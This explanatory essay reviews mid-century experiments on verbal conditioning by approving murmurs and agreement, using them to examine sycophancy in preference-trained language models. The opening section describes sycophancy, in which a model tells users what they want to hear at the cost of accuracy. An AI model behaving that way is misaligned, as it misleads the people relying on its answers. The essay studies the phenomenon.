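# Verbal conditioning without awareness, and what it implies about agreement in language models

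## What do conditioning, agreement and awareness mean here?

Verbal conditioning is a change in what a person says, caused by a listener responding favourably to some kinds of remark and not to others. Psychologists argued about it most in the 1950s and 1960s. In a typical experiment, a volunteer said single words, made up sentences or chatted, while the experimenter murmured "mm-hmm" or said "good" after utterances of one chosen kind. Those utterances often became more frequent, and many speakers could not explain afterwards what had happened. Some psychologists concluded that approval can shape speech without the speaker's knowledge. Others replied that the speakers had worked out what the experimenter wanted and gone along with it, and that a few vague questions at the end of the session would not reveal this.

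The dispute bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their output also comes to agree with people after training on approval. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to produce answers that match what the user believes or wants to hear, even when this makes them less accurate. Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers that human or automated raters prefer. The comparison with human speakers assumes, without having shown it, that the models have no conscious intent and so do not mean to flatter anyone. This assumption makes the old experiments worth rereading, because they were designed to test whether people can also drift towards what pleases a listener without meaning to.

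### Conditioning

Suppose a cat scratches at a door about twice a morning. Its owner starts opening the door each time, and within a week the cat scratches ten times a morning. This is operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an act change how often it recurs.

The reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, here the opening of the door. The response class is the set of acts that bring the reinforcer, here any scratch at the door, hard or soft, with either paw. In experiments on speech, it is the set of utterances that the experimenter reinforces, such as plural nouns. The operant level is the rate of the behaviour before any reinforcement, here two scratches a morning. The contingency is the rule that links the response class to the reinforcer, here that the door opens after a scratch. Extinction is the decline in scratching that follows if the owner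 stops opening the door.

None of these terms refers to what the cat wants or understands. Verplanck applied them to human conversation in *The operant, from rat to man*, a paper of the mid-1950s. He insisted that an experimenter cannot settle in advance which events will reinforce a behaviour. A practised experimenter can often guess, but the test is whether the rate of the behaviour changes. In 1951, a class at Harvard tried to condition people's choice of words with "mmm-hmm". Only a few of the experimenters got clear results, and they tended to be socially adept and have some prestige, so whether the murmur was a reinforcer depended on who made it.

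If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, then saying that reinforcers strengthen behaviour is empty. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, raised this difficulty against earlier theories of learning. The experiments on speech mostly avoid it because they test two narrower predictions, either of which can fail. A particular murmur after a particular kind of word should raise the frequency of that kind of word above its operant level, and the frequency should fall again when the murmuring stops.

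### Agreement as reward and agreement as response

Agreement can be either a reinforcer or a response. A listener who says "you're right" is providing a reinforcer for whatever the speaker just said. If the speaker says "yes, I think so too", that agreement is a response, which the listener may then reinforce with a smile.

Agreement can be the reward in conditioning or the behavior that is rewarded. These cases are easy to confuse because both fill a conversation with assent, but they have different implications. A man who voices more and more opinions because his listener keeps agreeing with them has not adopted anyone else's view, though the listener may have adopted his or pretended to. He begins to resemble a sycophantic model only if he receives approval for agreeing and agrees more as a result.

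Most of the classic experiments reinforced something other than agreement. *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965), a doctoral dissertation, reviews studies that reinforced plural nouns, sentences beginning with "I" or "we", or statements of opinion. Saying a plural noun doesn't commit the speaker to any view. In Verplanck's conversation experiment, the listener's agreement was the reinforcer, but a sentence counted as an opinion if it opened with words such as "I think that" or "I believe that", whatever view followed. The work on nouns and pronouns can still show whether approval changes what people say and whether they know it, but applying those findings to agreement requires separate evidence.

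### Five things a speaker may or may not know

The question of whether a speaker was "aware" contains several questions. Suppose Anna has lunch with a new colleague who says "you're right" whenever she criticises the company's management, and otherwise just listens. By the end of the meal she is criticising management twice as often as she did at the start. That evening, a friend asks her about the lunch.

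| What Anna may know | What she can report |
|---|---|
| That a reinforcer occurred | He kept telling her she was right. |
| Which responses it followed | He said it after her remark about bonuses, and after the one about the car park. |
| The rule linking the two | She has no idea. He seemed a friendly man. |
| That her own speech changed | She did complain more as lunch went on, and puts it down to a bad night's sleep. |
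| That she meant to comply | She was not trying to please him. |

Anna noticed the reinforcer and the change in herself, and she remembers some of the remarks that earned the reinforcer. She missed the rule because she never saw what those remarks had in common. She also had no wish to oblige.

Knowing the rule is separate from intending to comply with it or to please. Anna might have noticed the rule by the main course and kept complaining because she enjoys it, or praised the management out of contrariness. She might also have set out to charm her colleague without knowing what would work. In this report, "awareness" without qualification means being able to report the contingency, which Anna cannot do.

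Speakers in real experiments have differed in what they noticed. In a series of experiments by Verplanck, students worked for "points", each marked by the tap of a pencil on the table. The instructions fully explained the reinforcer but didn't mention the response, which might be slapping an ankle or touching the chin. The students' behaviour changed in an orderly way, and Verplanck found no fixed relation between that change and their ability to say which act had earned the points. When he and a colleague went back to murmuring after chosen kinds of word, most speakers noticed the murmurs. A typical comment was that the experimenter had seemed to like nouns for a while and then stopped caring. A speaker who said this was aware of the reinforcer and had at least a rough idea of the response.

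Stating the rule correctly does not settle the matter either, because people can state a rule and then not follow it. Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp gave college students 110 picture cards to sort into two piles. The students had to discover that cards showing one object belonged on the right and cards showing several belonged on the left. Before placing each card, they said aloud what rule they were using. The experimenter said "right" to one group for stating the correct rule, wherever they then put the card, and to another group for placing the card correctly, whatever rule they had stated. After a student gave ten correct responses in a row, the experimenter began calling four in every ten correct responses wrong.

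In the last fifty trials of Verplanck's experiment in *Unaware of where's awareness*, the students who were told "right" for stating the rule stated it on 92.2 per cent of trials but put the card in the correct pile on only 76.8 per cent. Those who were told "right" for placing the card correctly stated some workable version of the rule on 48.4 per cent of trials and placed 71.8 per cent correctly. He took both gaps to show that stating a rule and the behaviour it supposedly directs can each occur without the other. The first gap is the better evidence, because guessing could explain the second. With only two piles, students who followed the rule whenever they stated it and guessed on the other trials would have placed about 74 per cent correctly, slightly more than the second group did.

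### Where the question came from

Edward Thorndike, known for his work with animals in puzzle boxes in the 1890s, gave the idea of automatic reward its modern form. His law of effect held that when an act brings satisfaction, the connection between the situation and the act grows stronger, so the act becomes more likely when the situation returns. Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that, on this account, the learner does not come to expect the reward. Loosely speaking, the animal comes to "feel like" making the response. Thorndike thought rewards worked the same way on people, often without their knowing it. Postman quotes his line that a reward acted "unconsciously and directly, much as sunlight acts upon plants".

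In one of Thorndike's experiments, people judged which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and the experimenter said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot on it. Thorndike excluded everyone who caught on to the blot. The rest insisted that they were judging length, but they still came to choose the blotted card much more often. In another experiment, people said which of two Christmas cards they preferred. When they picked one with gold on it, the experimenter said, "Yes, I like that one, too." Many came to pick gold consistently.

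Here plain agreement was the reinforcer. Hearst says it is tricky to decide which participants had noticed the rule, and adds that later researchers seriously doubt whether such tasks produce learning without awareness at all. A person who thinks "he seems to like the shiny ones" has nearly stated the rule, but might never mention it unless asked.

In 1934, Thorndike and a colleague, Rock, tried to avoid the problem by inferring awareness from the shape of the learning curve. *The Influence of a Period of 'Incidental' Learning Upon Subsequent Learning* (Porter, 1936) describes both of their tasks. In the verbal task, the experimenter read out words and people answered with whatever came to mind. Answers counted as right if they continued a familiar sequence, such as "truly" after "yours", and wrong if they were connected by meaning, such as "mine". In the motor task, people put a finger on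 a tack at the centre of a block's underside, which they could see only in a mirror, and tried to place a stylus on the matching spot on top, which they could not see. The experimenter said "right" only when the stylus landed within one quadrant around that spot. People improved gradually in both tasks. Thorndike and Rock reasoned that anyone who had grasped the principle would have jumped to a high score, so a gradual rise meant that people were learning without knowing what they learned.

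Irwin, Kauffman, Prior and Weaver undermined this inference within the year. They repeated the word task in 1934 and, as Bulgarella recounts, told some participants the principle. These people also improved gradually. Someone can understand a rule without being able to produce "truly" quickly on demand, so gradual improvement doesn't show whether the learner knows the rule. In 1952 Postman and Jarrett ran the task again and asked for the principle after every twenty words. Most people could eventually state it, and those who never could showed no significant learning. But those who did state it had begun to improve before they did so. They may have learned before they became aware of the principle, or they may have had a partial idea that they were not yet ready to put into words.

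Porter also noticed that Thorndike and Rock's participants intended to learn. They were trying to be right but, on Thorndike's reading, didn't know what they were getting better at. Intention and awareness were therefore already separate in one of the earliest experiments on the question.

The argument over curves reflected a disagreement about what a word like "right" does. It may please the hearer, and it certainly informs him. Wallach and Henle, whose work Postman describes, tried to remove the information. They told people the study was about extrasensory perception and that an answer that was right once might not be right the next time. Under those instructions, people repeated rewarded answers no more often than punished ones. If reward worked automatically, whatever people understood by it, the cover story should have made no difference. Postman still considered learning without awareness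 an open issue, because nobody had devised a reward that demonstrably carried no information.

B. F. Skinner, the Harvard behaviourist whose work with rats and pigeons had supplied most of the vocabulary of operant conditioning, extended reinforcement to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He treated talking as behaviour that affects the world through other people. Someone in a stuffy room can open the window, or can say that the room is stuffy and let another person open it. In the second case the listener supplies the reinforcer. On this view, speech needs no special kind of learning, only a community of listeners who respond to some utterances and ignore others, and a listener's nod is a reinforcer, like the rat's food pellet.

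The theory leaves open whether the speaker is aware of the conditioning. For a behaviourist, conditioning has occurred if the rate of a response rises with reinforcement and falls without it, and Verplanck wrote that nothing the subject says afterwards could change that. His opponents could accept all the response curves and still hold that the speaker had figured out the rule and chosen to follow it. Skinner's book could not be used to settle the dispute because it contains hardly any experimental evidence for its propositions, as even the admiring writer of a foreword to the reprint concedes. The experiments came from others, beginning with Joel Greenspoon, who murmured "mmm-hmm" whenever a volunteer said a plural noun.

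## Did approving murmurs change which words people said?

Greenspoon took the murmur he used from psychotherapists. Carl Rogers had popularized a "non-directive" therapy, in which the therapist mostly listens and lets the client decide what to talk about. According to Behavior Analysis History's *Greenspoon, Joel*, Greenspoon argued that these therapists' "um-hmm" and "uh-huh" were reinforcers. If so, a therapist who murmured more readily at memories of childhood than at worries about money would be directing the client to talk more and more about childhood.

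### Greenspoon's two sounds

A therapy session is a poor place to test whether approving murmurs change what people say, because a client has many reasons to stay on a subject. In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (1955), Greenspoon had volunteers say whatever single words came to mind. Some heard either "mm-hmm" or "huh-uh" after every plural noun, others heard one of those sounds after every word that was not a plural noun, and a control group heard neither. Greenspoon had also tried a light and a tone in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, as Tohge notes in *Discrimination and Contiguity Procedures in Verbal Conditioning* (1970).

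Volunteers who heard "mm-hmm" after plural nouns said more plural nouns than the control group did. Later accounts disagree about the effect of "huh-uh". Thaver (1966), in *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, reports that it had none. Makokian (1968), in *Verbal Conditioning as a Function of Drive, Incentive and Pre-Experimental Subject-Experimenter Interaction*, reports that Greenspoon conditioned every group except the one that heard "huh-uh" after plural nouns. Her account implies that "huh-uh", which usually means "no", made people say more non-plural words when it followed them. That result is odd, but so is the response class, which includes verbs, adjectives, singular nouns and nearly everything else a person might say, and was therefore already common before the experimenter responded.

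Disapproval may work better alongside approval. *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement*, a later experiment, found that approval alone made a response more frequent, and that adding disapproval made the effect significantly larger. A speaker who hears both sounds also gets more information about which words are wanted, so the result doesn't show that disapproval has an effect on its own.

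Greenspoon said his volunteers could report neither the sounds nor the change in their own speech. This claim drew other psychologists to the method as much as his result with plural nouns did. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Salzinger, who worked on verbal conditioning himself, dates this phase of research from Greenspoon's study and recalls that many behaviourists then spent a good deal of time simply finding out how to make one class of words or another more frequent.

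### The Harvard replication

Wilson and Verplanck had a replication ready by June 1955. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, fifteen psychology students tested fellow students, nearly always alone with the subject in the subject's own room. They described the experiment as a study of college students' vocabulary and told the subject to say words without repeating any, counting or making sentences.

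Each speaker was to say 800 words. The experimenter gave no reinforcement during the first 100, reinforced either plural nouns or adverbs during the next 300, stopped for 100, and then reinforced the other class during the last 300. To reinforce a word, half the experimenters said "mmm-hmmm" or "good" in a casual voice, and the other half silently wrote it down with an obvious movement of the pen.

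The results are easier to read with an example. The figures for this speaker, Ruth, are invented.

| Period | Words | Minutes | Plural nouns | Plural nouns per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement | 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| "Mm-hmm" after plural nouns | 300 | 15 | 60 | 4.0 |
| No reinforcement | 100 | 5 | 14 | 2.8 |

Ruth's operant level is 2.0 plural nouns a minute. Her count goes from 10 to 60, but the second period is three times as long, so the count exaggerates the change. Her rate rises from 2.0 to 4.0 a minute when plural nouns are reinforced, an increase of (4.0 − 2.0) ÷ 2.0, or 100 per cent. When the murmurs stop, it falls to 2.8, a drop of (4.0 − 2.8) ÷ 4.0, or 30 per cent. She speaks twenty words a minute throughout, so talking faster does not explain the increase.

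Ruth is close to the typical speaker at Harvard. The rate of saying plural nouns rose in 13 of 14 speakers, with a median increase of 95 per cent. Wilson and Verplanck calculated that a result like this would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times. Speakers said a median of 21 words a minute, and reinforcement did not significantly change that pace. When the experimenters stopped reinforcing plural nouns, the rate of saying them fell in 8 of the 11 speakers with available figures, which could easily be chance. Wilson and Verplanck thought that 100 words were too few to show extinction properly.

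Writing a word down worked about as well as praising it. The rate rose in 6 of 7 speakers when the experimenter wrote and in all 7 when the experimenter spoke. The effect may therefore not have required warm approval. Perhaps the listener only had to single a word out.

Individual increases ran from 6 per cent to 2,800 per cent, but a huge percentage mostly means that the speaker started from a very low rate. Suppose that another invented speaker, Paul, talks at Ruth's pace and says one plural noun in his first 100 words and 30 in the next 300. His rate rises 900 per cent, from 0.2 to 2.0 a minute, though he still says plural nouns only half as often as she does.

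Murmured approval can make a word more frequent only if the speaker says it in the first place, and nine of the 16 speakers said no adverbs before reinforcement. Among the other seven, the rate of adverbs rose in six, and the median change across all seven was a 500 per cent increase.

Wilson and Verplanck's second experiment largely removes the concern that plural nouns simply become more common as people run through the obvious words. The experimenters reinforced either words about travel or words about living things, and counted both. The reinforced class rose in 14 of 16 speakers, with a median increase of 175 per cent, while the other class did not change significantly. This time the speakers went on for 200 words after reinforcement stopped. Use of the reinforced class then fell in 13 of the 16 and stayed level in two, with a median fall of 45 per cent.

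One speaker's rate rose by 7,600 per cent, to 77 times the operant level. If that person spoke at a steady pace, only one of the first hundred words can have belonged to the class, and about three-quarters of the later words must have.

Many speakers settled on a narrower class of words than the experimenter had in mind, such as place names when the class was travel. This makes sense because people tend to list related words together. Someone who says "Boston" and hears "good" can easily think of Chicago and Denver next, and may keep naming places for some time.

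The replication's weak point is its scoring, because the student who murmured approval also kept the tally and knew which class of words was supposed to rise. Plural nouns are usually easy to identify, but scorers could disagree about whether "bridge" has anything to do with travel. Generous scoring could have added to the median rise of 175 per cent, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Most speakers also noticed the murmurs or the writing, unlike Greenspoon's speakers, so the replication supports his finding about words better than his claim about what people can report.

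### Sentences on cards

Taffel's task, published in 1955, made both the scoring and the operant level easier to manage. The speaker sees a series of index cards, each with a past-tense verb in the middle and the pronouns "I", "you", "he", "she", "they" and "we". For each card, the speaker makes up a sentence that begins with one of the pronouns and contains the verb. The experimenter says nothing for the first 20 cards, then says "good" whenever a sentence begins with "I" or "we".

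Every card now gives the speaker one chance to make the response, and anyone can hear whether the sentence began with "I". A speaker with no preference among the pronouns would use "I" or "we" on about a third of the cards, so the experimenter nearly always has something to reinforce, and the rate has plenty of room to rise. Taffel found that speakers who heard "good" used these two pronouns significantly more than speakers who did not. The drawback is that a speaker who wonders why the experimenter is saying "good" has very few possible reasons to consider.

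Taffel, who was mainly interested in anxiety, grouped his speakers by their scores on a questionnaire. Those with medium or high anxiety conditioned better than those with low anxiety. Makokian describes two later studies that found no such relation, one of which mixed praise with poker chips, cigarettes and candy.

Researchers kept using the cards after they had moved on from the question about anxiety. By 1966, according to Thaver, most experiments in the field used Greenspoon's procedure, Taffel's, or a slight variation on one of them. Buss and Durkee offered three verbs on each card and reinforced the most hostile one. Leventhal reinforced "he" and "they". Other experimenters reinforced verbs of talking or of muscular activity, such as "hopping". Some replaced "good" with a light or a bell. Most of the speakers were college students or psychiatric patients, but the procedure also worked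 with children.

### How often it worked

Leonard Krasner reviewed the early studies in 1958. Tohge, citing him, says that most researchers after Greenspoon and Taffel confirmed their findings and a few reported negative results. Krasner is also cited for the figure of 29 studies out of 31. According to Thaver, those 29 studies showed no evidence that the speakers were aware, so the figure doesn't measure how often conditioning succeeded.

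A tally of published studies probably overstates the effect, because students who try the experiment and fail seldom write a paper about it. Verplanck's Harvard class, in which only a few experimenters succeeded, is a rare record of such failures. Yet Wilson and Verplanck concluded that the Greenspoon effect "is easily reproduced". In *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, Verplanck explained the failures by arguing that a murmur works only if the speaker cares how the experimenter responds. When he had speakers write down a point at each signal, so that they could not ignore it, failures became much less common. But this changed the experiment, because a person who is collecting points knows that there is something to get right.

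In some of the experiments that found no effect, two opposite effects may have cancelled out. Mandler and Kaplan repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1956 and found no conditioning overall. They then asked the speakers how they had interpreted the experimenter's "mm-hmm", which can encourage someone to go on or signal that the listener has heard enough. Those who had heard it as approval had said more of the reinforced words, and those who had heard it as disapproval had said fewer. This is evidence against the idea that the sound strengthens words automatically, however the speaker interprets it, though speakers may also have decided what the sound meant after noticing what they had said. The pattern doesn't always hold, since one of the Harvard speakers thought it was bad to have a word written down but still said more of those words.

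When conditioning did occur, it often worked as it does in animals. A rat that gets food for only some of its lever presses keeps pressing longer after the food stops than a rat that got food every time. Makokian cites several studies in which spoken responses that had received approval only some of the time also died out more slowly. Speakers who had received more reinforcements also produced more of the response after reinforcement ended.

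It is less clear whether the change carried over to other tasks. Thaver describes an experiment by Timmons (1959) in which people received reinforcement for words related to buildings and then drew anything they liked. Their drawings had more to do with buildings than those of people who had received no reinforcement. But Drennen (1963) reinforced the future tense in one sentence-making task and found no effect in another, even though the second task kept some features of the first. In 1960, Greenspoon and Ward found no lasting effect when the experimenter and the surroundings changed. Thaver judged the evidence inconclusive. People who use more plural nouns with an experimenter who approves of those words may go back to talking normally with someone else.

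### The same "good" from different people

Solley and Long discovered by accident how much depends on the person giving the approval. In their experiments on perceptual learning, "uh-huh" worked for an experimenter with a soft voice but failed for a colleague who said it loudly. When both spoke softly, they got the same results. On another occasion, one of them left to fetch his glasses while the other chatted with the volunteer about her name and where she lived. The one who had left then ran the session and failed to condition her. After that, they made the chat part of the procedure and had the same man chat and say "uh-huh", which worked.

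A pleasant start doesn't always help, though. Simkins (1961) praised some people for their work on a set of tasks and berated others, then gave them a version of Taffel's cards. Those he had berated conditioned better than people who had heard nothing about their work. Those he had praised did no better than people who received no reinforcement on the cards. Perhaps people who have just been scolded are more willing to work for approval. But Kanfer and Karas had run an almost identical experiment in 1959 and found no difference between the effects of praise, blame and silence.

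If the experimenter matters this much, the effect might come from what experimenters hope to find. Robert Rosenthal had already run a series of experiments in which experimenters tended to get the results they expected. In *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966) tested for this in verbal conditioning. They hired 19 graduate students in engineering and applied physics as experimenters, and 60 women from a Boston secretarial school as speakers. The women completed four sets of 20 sentences using Taffel's procedure, and the experimenters said "good" after "I" and "we" in the last three sets. Each woman wrote her sentence down before reading it aloud, which left little room for recording errors.

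Every experimenter found a sheet of last-minute instructions on his desk. Half read that their speakers would condition well, and half that they would condition poorly. The sheets also gave them a reason to want one result or the other, by describing people who condition easily either as quick learners or as "like putty in the hands of advertisers and salesmen". The experimenters believed that their speakers had personalities like their own, so the description reflected on them too.

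The figures below are the average increase in sentences beginning with "I" or "we", from the first set of 20 to the last.

| | Expected conditioning | Did not expect conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted conditioning | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Did not want conditioning | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The results depended on whether an experimenter's wishes and expectations matched. Every experimenter who both wanted and expected conditioning, or neither wanted nor expected it, saw an average increase among his speakers. Only 56 per cent of the others did, about what chance would give. Neither wanting conditioning nor expecting it made a reliable difference by itself.

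The experimenters who neither expected nor wanted conditioning had the largest increase. They should have had the smallest if experimenters simply got the results they were looking for. Rosenthal and colleagues called the result surprising and tentatively explained it in terms of mood. An experimenter was in effect complimented if he was told that conditioning was a sign of cleverness and that his speakers would condition well, or that it was a sign of weakness and that his speakers would resist it. The others had in effect been told that they were probably unintelligent or easily led, and may have said "good" without much conviction.

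The speakers' ratings of the experimenters lend this some support. The women rated the men in the matched conditions as more casual, more courteous and a little more expressive in voice. Speakers who rated their experimenter's voice as more expressive also tended to show more conditioning, but both findings about voice were weak enough that they could be due to chance. Because the women gave their ratings after the session, having gone along with an experimenter's wishes may have led them to remember him more kindly.

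The result needed to be repeated before anyone could rely on it, because there were only 19 experimenters and nobody had predicted the pattern. There was also no group in which the experimenter stayed silent, so part of the increase in "I" and "we" may have been ordinary drift. But drift alone would not explain why the increase was so much larger under some experimenters than others, since all of them said "good" after the same pronouns. The experiment therefore gives little reason to dismiss verbal conditioning as scorers seeing what they hoped to see, though it does give a reason to doubt that "good" has the same effect whoever says it. Even in the matched conditions the change was modest, at about three sentences in twenty.

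Rosenthal and colleagues gave the speakers a questionnaire that measures how much people care about approval. Those with high scores did not condition any better than the others. Two earlier studies had found that such people do condition better, and a third had found no difference.

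## Does a listener's agreement make people voice more opinions?

A volunteer who says single words while a stranger murmurs in response knows he is in an experiment. Verplanck wanted to find out whether approval would also change what people say in ordinary conversation, when they don't know they are being studied. For *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, published in 1955, he sent students to chat with people they knew and respond to every opinion they heard. Ronald M. Dworkin had first tried this as an undergraduate course project.

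### Half an hour with an agreeable friend

Seventeen students from a course on the psychology of learning acted as experimenters. All of them had already conditioned rats to press a bar and people to tap their chins. For this experiment they talked to 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, but also a date, an uncle and a stranger. Seventeen of the conversations took place in student rooms, and others in restaurants, in private homes, on a hospital ward and over the telephone. The topics included holidays, Marxism, architecture and Liberace.

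In four of the five groups, the student spent the first ten minutes letting the other person talk and counting, and asked "What did you say?" if the talk slowed. The students never contributed thoughts of their own at any point in the conversation. During the next ten minutes, the student responded to every opinion. Some students agreed by saying "you're right" or "that's so", or by nodding and smiling if they had no chance to speak. Others repeated the opinion back in different words. For the last ten minutes, the student either stopped responding or disagreed with each opinion.

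A remark counted as an opinion only if it opened with a phrase such as "I think" or "it seems to me", so "The chapel is ugly" did not count. The students tallied the opinions minute by minute, disguising the marks as doodles or making them in the margin of a book. One speaker asked his experimenter what she was doodling, and was satisfied when she showed him.

People might voice more opinions simply because a conversation has been going for a while. To test this, Verplanck had the fifth group of students agree from the start, go silent for ten minutes and then agree again. The figures below are the median share of a speaker's statements that were opinions.

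| | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups (17 speakers) | No reinforcement: 0.320 | Agreement or paraphrase: 0.558 | Silence or disagreement: 0.333 |
| Fifth group (7 speakers) | Agreement: 0.574 | Silence: 0.302 | Agreement: 0.603 |

Opinions made up a larger share of what each of the 24 speakers said when the student began responding to them, or, in the fifth group, resumed responding. The share fell for 21 of the 24 when the student stopped responding or began disagreeing. If the responses had no effect and each speaker's share was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for all 24 in about one of every 17 million experiments. The fifth group also rules out warming up as the explanation, because its speakers gave as many opinions in the first ten minutes as the others did in the second ten.

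People did not talk significantly more when their listener agreed. The median pace in the four groups was 5.3 statements a minute in the first ten-minute period, 5.7 in the second and 5.2 in the third. At that pace, a speaker with a typical share of opinions would have voiced 17 opinions in the first period, 32 in the second and 17 in the third. The speaker's other remarks would have dropped from 36 to 25 and then recovered to 35, so the extra opinions mostly replaced other kinds of statements.

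The additional opinions in Verplanck's study may have replaced statements of fact, or the speakers may have gone on making the same sort of remark and put "I think" in front of it more often. People often use that phrase to soften a claim, and someone who says "I think the chapel is ugly" may be less sure of it than someone who says "The chapel is ugly". Verplanck counted phrases and did not measure conviction, so his result doesn't show that the speakers came to hold more views, or to hold them more strongly.

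Repeating speakers' opinions back to them increased how often they gave opinions about as much as agreeing did. Among the nine speakers who began without reinforcement and then heard agreement, the median share of opinions rose to 1.76 times its earlier level. Among the eight who heard paraphrases, it rose to 2.02 times, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect of paraphrase varied much more. It produced both the smallest change in the experiment, an increase of 5 per cent, and the largest, to more than eleven times the earlier level. Verplanck suspected that the students had paraphrased in many different ways, and pointed out that such a large increase is possible only for someone who gave very few opinions at first.

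Since paraphrase worked, the speakers may not have needed approval. A person whose friend has been nearly mute for ten minutes may be glad of any sign that the friend is listening. In Wilson and Verplanck's experiment, silently writing a word down raised its frequency about as well as saying "good" did. It would have helped if the opinion study had included a condition where the student said "that's so" after remarks that were not opinions. If that had also produced more opinions, a responsive listener would be enough to explain the result, regardless of which remarks the listener responded to.

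During the last ten minutes, seven speakers left the room or fell silent. Some got angry and told the student that he was being disagreeable or did not seem interested. When students contradicted them, some speakers cited facts to support their opinions, and others changed the subject. Silence and disagreement seem to have reduced opinions by similar amounts, but Verplanck's table for this comparison appears to swap the numbers of speakers in the two conditions, so it is not clear which figures belong to which condition.

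### What the speakers noticed

Verplanck reported that no speaker showed any sign of knowing that he was in an experiment or that someone was deliberately steering him, or of finding the conversation peculiar. He inferred this from the speakers' behavior and did not interview them afterwards. Students also had to abandon the experiment whenever a speaker seemed suspicious, which happened in a few cases. The results therefore exclude those speakers, which partly explains why Verplanck could report no signs of suspicion.

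A speaker can also notice the contingency without suspecting an experiment. Suppose Martin thinks, "Tom keeps agreeing with me tonight, so I'll tell him what I really think of the dean." He would show none of the signs Verplanck's students were watching for. One speaker in the fifth group gave the student "queer, searching glances" when the agreement resumed, perhaps because of the opinions the student was now endorsing.

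Still, Verplanck's speakers were less likely than volunteers making sentences from Taffel's cards to work out what the psychologist wanted and supply it, because they did not know a psychologist was involved. They may have wanted to please a friend, but people want that in most conversations, and the speakers had presumably wanted it during the first ten minutes too.

Verplanck reports that he once described the experiment to someone, who then tried it on him in the same casual conversation. He voiced more opinions without realising what was happening. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even people who understand how agreement affects talk can fail to notice when it is affecting them.

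### What the students may have contributed

As in the Harvard experiments on single words, the student who gave the approval also did the scoring. Only one of the 17 students managed to tape a conversation. Verplanck saw that the students might therefore have produced the result themselves, either by making up their data, since they knew what he expected, or because suggestion changed what they heard.

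He wrote that the first possibility "can be rejected without hesitation", because of the students' earlier work and the internal consistency of the figures. He also asked whether anyone had broken off a conversation because the results were disappointing, and nobody said they had. He reported every completed experiment except one, whose data he could not transcribe accurately. But these assurances depend largely on the students' word. Three others in the class of twenty had said they could not undertake the experiment at all. If any of them had tried it and failed, the record of 24 out of 24 would be less impressive.

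Mishearing alone could explain the recorded increase in opinions only if the student made many mistakes in applying a rule about the first few words of a sentence. If opinions had stayed at 32 per cent throughout, the typical speaker's 57 statements in the second period would have included about 18 opinions, and the student would have had to mistake 14 of the other 39 for opinions.

A student could more easily have made the opposite mistake and missed opinions in the first period. Having to reply to each opinion in the second period would have kept him alert, but in the first he only had to make a mark. If opinions were equally common in both periods, he would have had to miss about 13 out of 30 in the first. Neither kind of error seems likely to explain the whole increase, though the two together could have exaggerated it. The odds of one in 17 million don't rule out such errors, because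 they only measure how likely the result was to occur by chance.

Robert Rosenthal, who also ran the study in which engineering students said "good" during Taffel's card task, later ran experiments that make it harder to dismiss the students' expectations. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1963) describes three in which people looked at photographs of faces and rated how successful each person had been, from −10 for unsuccessful to +10 for successful. Most people would normally have rated these faces near the middle. Some experimenters heard beforehand that their average would probably be about +5, and others that it would be about −5. All of them read the same instructions aloud. There were 30 experimenters and about 375 raters, and in each experiment every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ones.

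Expectations affected work with rats too. Rats learned better when students believed they came from a bright strain than when students believed they were dull, although the rats did not really differ. When Rosenthal explained this at the end of one study, the students with "dull" rats were interested to hear how he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat really was dull. Verplanck's students could likewise have been sincere but wrong when he questioned them.

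Cheating did not explain these results. The few cases Rosenthal knew of tended to weaken the effect, as when students prodded a supposedly dull rat to make it perform. Experimenters made few recording errors, although the more biased experimenters made more and larger errors in the direction they expected. He therefore thought the experimenters must have changed what people did, and the most obvious explanation to consider was verbal conditioning. An experimenter who hopes for high ratings may seem slightly more pleased whenever he hears one.

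If Verplanck's students did something similar, they would have influenced the speakers without falsifying anything. A student who leaned forward at the words "I think" would have encouraged the opinion before saying "you're right". The listener would then have caused a real increase in opinions, but the spoken agreement would have caused only part of it.

Verplanck had one more argument against suggestion. Some of his students were openly sceptical about the experiment, and people sometimes resist suggestion. Rosenthal found such resistance in experimenters who had a strong incentive or clear instructions to bias their results. They tended to get the opposite of what they had been led to expect. If expectation alone had produced Verplanck's results, the sceptics should have pulled some of the speakers the other way, but none of the 24 moved in that direction. However, Verplanck did not report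 the sceptics' results separately or say how many sceptics there were.

Invention is harder to judge from the data, because a careful liar will produce consistent figures. In *People studying people* (1997), Rosnow and Rosenthal describe how Hyman and his associates tested for it in opinion surveys. They hired 15 interviewers, who did not know that some respondents were actors and that they were being taped. One actor played a hostile, suspicious bigot who avoided answering. Four interviewers made up much of what they reported about him. They also cheated more than the others with an actor who politely qualified everything he said, although the group as a whole cheated less with him than with the bigot.

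Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that survey interviewers are often part-timers with little interest in the research, so it would be unfair to assume that Verplanck's students also cheated at a rate of one in four. But interviewers cheated most when the interview was most unpleasant, and the students had the unpleasant task of ignoring or contradicting a friend for ten minutes while secretly counting his sentences. Inventing the last few minutes of a tally would have been easier than finishing the conversation.

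Azrin, Holz and colleagues (1961) took up the same subject in *The Control of the Content of Conversation Through Reinforcement* (reprinted in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* in 1973). Repeating the experiment settles these doubts only if someone other than the experimenter, who doesn't know when the agreement began, counts the opinions from a recording. Verplanck himself recommended tape recorders and independent judges, but warned that the experimenter would still have to decide on the spot which remarks to agree with.

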